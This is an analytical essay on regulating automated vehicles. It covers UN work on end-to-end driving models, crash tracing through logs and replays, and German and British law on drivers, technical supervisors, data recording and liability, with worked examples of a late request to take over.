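Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems to the UN group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper says these systems respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less, since they depend less on detailed maps. Depending less on maps could also improve safety, given that a map error helped set the Cruise car moving again. Japan is concerned that people have little insight into how the model reaches its decisions, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash.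 The paper proposes a process instead of specific rules. The group would identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then consider amendments.

A simplified description of such a model is

action = f(inputs, memory, weights).

The inputs are the current sensor readings, the memory is what the model retains from earlier moments, and the weights are the numbers set during training. A log of inputs and outputs records only the sensor readings and the car's action, so it can show that the car braked late for a visible pedestrian but not whether the model failed to detect her or misjudged where she would go. Even if the car displays detected objects on a screen, the model may not have used them to decide what to do.

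A log of good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a taxi that has yielded at a thousand marked crossings might be responding to the painted stripes rather than the pedestrians.

Investigators can learn more if the manufacturer has kept the exact version of the model. They can replay the recorded inputs and change one thing at a time, for example removing the van or moving the pedestrian half a metre. If the model brakes without the van there, the van was probably part of the cause. Tracking depends on what a car would have done in other circumstances, so these experiments can provide good evidence about it even if nobody can explain how the model works internally.

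However, the replay has to be faithful. Images that begin seven seconds before a collision may not be enough to reconstruct the model's memory, and compressed images may differ from those the model received. Small differences in timing can change the result. An edited scene may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's reaction could be misleading. If the replayed car brakes earlier than the real one did, the later recorded images no longer match its position, so investigators need a simulator to continue.

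Tracing also changes when a model learns from data, because no engineer approved the assumptions it acquired, such as one about people beside vans. An audit therefore has to document the decisions people did make when they chose the training data, set the tests and released the model. In October, the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System" along these lines, covering data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring. Under the proposal, updated models would not need to be approved again. This is risky, because retraining a model to handle roadworks better could make it worse with pedestrians. At a minimum, the manufacturer should repeat the tests behind each important safety claim before releasing a new version.

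### Disputes left for the second phase

The group in charge of the next round of rule-making holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its draft mandate runs until January 2029, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments are expected. The group must decide by consensus and keep its proposals technology-neutral, which may make it difficult to write special requirements for end-to-end systems.

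The United Kingdom has found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. It asks whether to align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it. Alignment seems the best choice, because manufacturers have less reason to take a requirement seriously if auditors have no instructions to check it. The UK has also asked what a vehicle should record and report after it has come to a safe stop. The Cruise crash shows why this matters, since the worst part of it began after the car had briefly stopped.

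According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures and wants more uniform audits of safety management systems. Such a plan could specify in advance who has the authority to ground the cars and on what evidence, which Cruise's leaders had to decide the day after the crash.

The Commission is also studying *safety performance indicators*, which include early warnings such as near misses. It tested several on SHRP2, a collection of recordings from ordinary American drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 83.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for distance to the vehicle ahead and 50% for guessing.

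These scores are respectable, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of dangerous moments and 20% of ordinary ones, and one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. For every 10,000 moments, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms and an average of 0.8 true ones. Indicators like this could help an authority notice that a fleet has become riskier since a software update, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular manoeuvre was unsafe. Automated cars may also get into dangerous situations in different ways from the human drivers in the data.

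Another proposal under discussion would let a supplier obtain approval for an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as suppliers already do for lights and tyres. In its October paper on the proposal, the UK points out that authorities would not have to repeat the assessment for every model that uses the system. It also warns that the companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The supplier might then know that its system misjudges people beside vans, while the carmaker chooses the city and the speed limit without knowing this.

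## Who answers for the vehicle in German and British law

German and British lawmakers have tried to decide in advance who answers for a crash when nobody is driving in the ordinary sense. Under German law, a Level 3 car still has a legal driver, and a driverless car must have a human supervisor. British law will make a company answer for how the car drives and protect the person inside from prosecution for the car's driving.

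### The German driver who may look away

Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017. Under its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, last amended May 2026), anyone who switches on the automation and uses it to control the car is still the driver. That person may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. The driver must take over when the system asks, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A court would probably expect a driver who is reading to notice heavy hail on the roof, but not a faded lane marking.

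The system must also recognise when a person needs to drive and alert them early enough to take over, and the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the system can do this.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), states that the owner is liable for a crash whether or not anyone was at fault. The exception is force majeure, which generally does not include software errors. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they took proper care. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, and the limit for injuries caused by automated driving is €10 million, twice the usual amount.

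A Level 3 car must also record its position and the time when the automation is in use and when it asks the driver to take over. The authorities that punish traffic offences may request these data, and so may people who need them for a legal claim over a crash.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles since 28 July 2021, but only in approved operating areas, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). Each vehicle needs a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle. The supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch it constantly, as the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains. The owner can do the job or appoint someone else.

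Suppose a lorry blocks a street and the only way past is across a solid line.

1. The vehicle may not break a traffic rule on its own initiative, so it stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes a way past and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
3. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.
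4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre.

If the supervisor specifies a different manoeuvre, the vehicle must check it and stay stopped if it would endanger anyone. The vehicle must also stop if the radio connection fails. A Waymo assistant does similar work, but under the German rule the duty to approve depends on the quality of the information. Under such a rule, the assistant in Austin should not have cleared the car to pass the school bus based on a poor picture.

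The Act also settles part of the dispute about whose reasons the vehicle should follow. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put protecting human life first and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) sets out the detailed rules. A supervisor needs an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, a driving licence, a clean enough record and training from the vehicle's manufacturer. Supervisors may use helpers with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must retrain these helpers every year and test them on simulated breakdowns. Helpers may approve manoeuvres, so the person who decides in a given case need not be an engineer.

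After a safe stop, the supervisor must find out why the vehicle stopped and whether it needed to, and document the answer, before letting it continue. If the stopped vehicle is endangering traffic, someone must remove it at once, and the inquiry takes place afterwards using the stored data. In the San Francisco case, this rule would have required a qualified person to write down what had happened, but it would not have prevented the dragging, because the Cruise car moved again to reach a safe stop.

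### What a German owner must record

The Act requires the owner of a driverless vehicle to store 13 kinds of data, and requires the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that the owner can do so.

| Data | What they could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Vehicle identification number and position | Which vehicle was involved, and where |
| Times when the automation was switched on and off | Whether the automation was driving |
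| Times of approved manoeuvres, and commands and information sent from outside | What the supervisor told the vehicle |
| Transmission delay and bandwidth | Whether the supervisor's picture was out of date |
| System monitoring data, including the software version | Whether the system had a fault, or a known weakness |
| Speed, acceleration, lights and power supply | What the vehicle did |
| Safety systems, their condition and what triggered them | Whether emergency braking worked |
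| Surroundings and weather | Whether conditions were suitable |

The owner must store these data when the supervisor intervenes, when the vehicle crashes or nearly crashes, when it swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, and when its operation is disrupted. Germany has required records of near-crashes since 2021, while the UN group is still debating them. The list of data does not include camera images or the objects that the software detected, though UN Regulation 185 requires both.

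The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) and the authority that approved the operating area may obtain the data, along with the supervisor's name and qualifications, to monitor safety. The KBA may pass non-personal data to universities, research institutes and public bodies for purposes such as crash research. People with a legal claim after a crash can demand information from the owner. The 2022 regulation appears to reserve the data for the two authorities, but the Act ranks above it.

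A family like Benavides Leon's would therefore know whom to ask and would not have to rely on a manufacturer to search its own servers. They might still need the manufacturer's help to read the data, because the regulation allows access through proprietary software or a proprietary interface.

The regulation gives the KBA two further powers that bear on tracking. It can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, and it must revoke a manufacturer's operating permit if the manufacturer withheld data essential to the decision to grant it. But the owner has to delete reports on maintenance and inspections after six months. The Key Largo plaintiffs began asking Tesla for crash data four years after the crash. After the same delay, a German owner could already have deleted the evidence of who had noticed a fault and what they did about it.

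### The British company that answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to vehicles that the government authorises as able to drive themselves safely and legally. Each authorisation names an *authorised self-driving entity*, the company that develops the car or possibly its software supplier, according to SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*. This entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet that standard. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*.

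The Act sets the safety standard at or above that of careful and competent human drivers. German test cases have to show that a driverless vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people. This sounds stricter but, like the UN rules, leaves unclear which drivers the vehicle should be compared with.

According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorisation must specify where each feature may operate and whether it needs a person on board. That person, the *user-in-charge*, is able to take control of the vehicle but is not controlling it. They commit no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven while the feature is on, but they keep a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. The most important exception to this immunity concerns a request to take over, which the Act calls a "transition demand". The request has a deadline, and the immunity does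 not cover what the car does after it passes.

Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator, which can be a company. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence. The Act does not require a supervisor with an engineering qualification, though the licensing regulations could add requirements for staff.

The information duties are the most promising part of the Act for tracing. The government can require companies to collect and share safety information. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits an offence, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Each company must also nominate an individual responsible for the information it provides. At Cruise, such a person would have had a personal reason to find out about the dragging before the company sent its report to the regulator.

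The Act also creates statutory inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Like the NTSB, they look for ways to reduce danger and do not assign blame. This could help with the public accountability gap, since people may speak more openly to an investigator who is not building a case against them.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

Most of the British scheme does not yet apply.

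| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| German rules for Level 3 drivers | In force since 2017 |
| German rules for driverless vehicles and technical supervisors | In force since July 2021, with detailed rules since July 2022 |
| British insurers' duty to compensate victims | In force under an Act of 2018 |
| British offences of tampering and fitting unsuitable parts, extended to automated vehicles | In force since 1 January 2026 |
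| British permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| British limits on marketing terms | In force from 7 January 2027 |
| British statement of safety principles | Draft; consultation closed on 9 September 2026 |
| British authorisation, user-in-charge immunity, operator licences and incident inspectors | Not yet operating; regulations still in preparation |

The commencement dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and the date for marketing comes from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The government gathered evidence on authorisation, operator licensing and incident investigation until March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport opened consultation on developing automated vehicles regulatory framework*. It published ten draft safety principles in June, according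 to Bourne's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full scheme. Until then no car can have an authorised feature, so nobody can have the immunity of a user-in-charge.

German law is in force but has been little used. In April 2026 the KBA told the parliamentary research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Driverless projects run under testing permits, which require a technical supervisor on site. Early that year BMW, like Mercedes-Benz, announced that it was dropping Level 3 because of high costs and weak demand.

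### One late request to take over

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling on a motorway at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, while its driver reads. (The figures are invented.) A works van is standing in the lane. The software recognises the problem 100 metres away and asks the driver to take over within ten seconds, but the car reaches the van in four. The driver is still reaching for the wheel when the car hits the van and injures a road worker. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², the car could have stopped in

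25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 39 metres,

so it had plenty of room if the software had braked instead of waiting for the driver.

| Question | Germany | Great Britain, once the scheme is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the worker first? | The owner's insurer | The car's insurer |
| Does the person in the driving seat answer for the crash? | Liable for damages unless they prove they took proper care | No driving offence, because the deadline had not passed |
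| Does the company answer for it? | Yes, if someone proves that the product was defective | Yes, to the regulator, and possibly to the insurer |

The German driver has a good defence. Reading was legal, and four seconds is near the bottom of the range of takeover times that Calvert and colleagues cite. But the worker's lawyer could argue that flashing lights or roadworks signs made the danger obvious before the system asked the driver to take over. The driver would then have to show that someone allowed to read could reasonably have missed them. British law is fairer to the driver here, because it does not make a driver who was using the car as the law intended prove they were careful.

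If the request had come 30 seconds before the van and the driver had gone on reading, the results under German and British law would be more alike. The German driver would have broken a clear duty to take over. The British user-in-charge would have lost their immunity after ten seconds and could face prosecution for what the car did next. The British company would still have to explain the crash, because an authorised car should be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond.

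Chen and Hynd write that a recorder showing the automated system in control would establish that the company is legally liable and the user-in-charge is not. That is right for the late request but not for the ignored one, although the automation was on at impact in both cases. An investigator also needs to know when the request came and how long the person had to respond. The German Level 3 record includes the time of the request, but not the van or why the software delayed the request.

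### Whether the named party meets the tracing condition

Legal liability determines who has to pay or face a penalty. The law can base it on a status such as ownership, because the main aim is to compensate the victim. Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew and could do. If the car belonged to the driver's sister, who was at home, German law would make her liable for the worker's injuries. This is a reasonable way to arrange insurance, but nobody would think she had done anything wrong.

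The German driver has a duty to take over and presumably knows it, so they satisfy the part of the tracing condition about accepting responsibility. But they probably do not know that the software is slow to recognise stationary vans. In the late-request crash they also had too little time to act, so under Flemisch and colleagues' rule they had less ability than their responsibility required.

Of the roles defined in either law, the technical supervisor comes closest to what the tracing condition requires. The supervisor is a specific person with training from the manufacturer and specified duties, whom the authorities can identify by name. On the research service's reading, the supervisor is liable only for a culpable breach of these duties, and the law does not presume such a breach. So the tracing condition probably holds for a manoeuvre that a supervisor approved on good data.

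It does not hold for everything else the vehicle does. A driverless car with the same weakness would hit the van without requesting anyone's approval, and a supervisor who is not required to watch it could hardly have intervened in four seconds. The supervisor also cannot change the software. If the law or the public held the supervisor responsible for the whole vehicle, then even with an engineering degree the supervisor would become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

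German rules on remote driving have a similar problem because they give remote drivers duties they cannot physically perform. Bird & Bird's *Germany* asks how a remote driver in a control centre could set up a warning triangle after a breakdown or wait at the scene of an accident, as drivers must.

The British company has much more power than any of these people, because it can rewrite the software for every car it has sold. But a company meets the tracing condition only if someone in it understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for its effects. The nominated individual might be that person, or might be a compliance manager who forwards accurate reports without understanding what they imply for road workers. The Act makes this individual responsible for the information, a narrower duty than responsibility for the driving. The user-in-charge's immunity could even widen the culpability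 gap, because it rightly protects someone who would be blamed unfairly but does not identify anyone who deserves the blame instead.

### Liability as a reason to learn

A defender of both laws could accept all of this and reply that liability gives companies an incentive to acquire the missing knowledge and power. A company that must pay for crashes has a reason to look for weaknesses, make a competent person responsible for them, and give that person the authority to ground the fleet. The law then need not find someone who already meets the tracing condition, because the company will train one. This reply has merit, since the tracing condition is meant to prevent harm and the companies that build these systems are able to learn about them.

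It works much less well for private owners. The sister in the example can't inspect the software, so her sensible response to liability is to buy insurance, which she must have anyway. The incentive reaches the manufacturer only if her insurer can recover the money. According to the research service, such claims often fail in Germany because software errors are hard to prove and claimants have limited access to the system's data.

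Suppose a weakness causes injuries costing €2 million a year and would cost €1 million a year to correct. A manufacturer that bore the full cost of the injuries would correct it. If insurers can prove only a quarter of their claims, the manufacturer pays €500,000 and saves money by leaving the weakness alone. Better records would therefore strengthen the incentive to prevent crashes, as well as help investigators after them. The new EU product liability directive should also help, because it treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

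Liability can also give a company a reason to avoid learning things that a plaintiff could use. The British offence of withholding safety information counters this incentive only for information the company already has. The duty to collect information therefore matters as much as the duty to share it, and the strength of the duty to collect will depend on regulations that the government is still writing.

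Where the incentive works, it also changes the moral judgement. An engineer who could not have known about the weakness is hard to blame for the road worker's injuries. But a manager who chose not to investigate, despite having the data, the budget and a legal reason to do so, is responsible in the same way as the pilot who could have checked the cockpit system before take-off.
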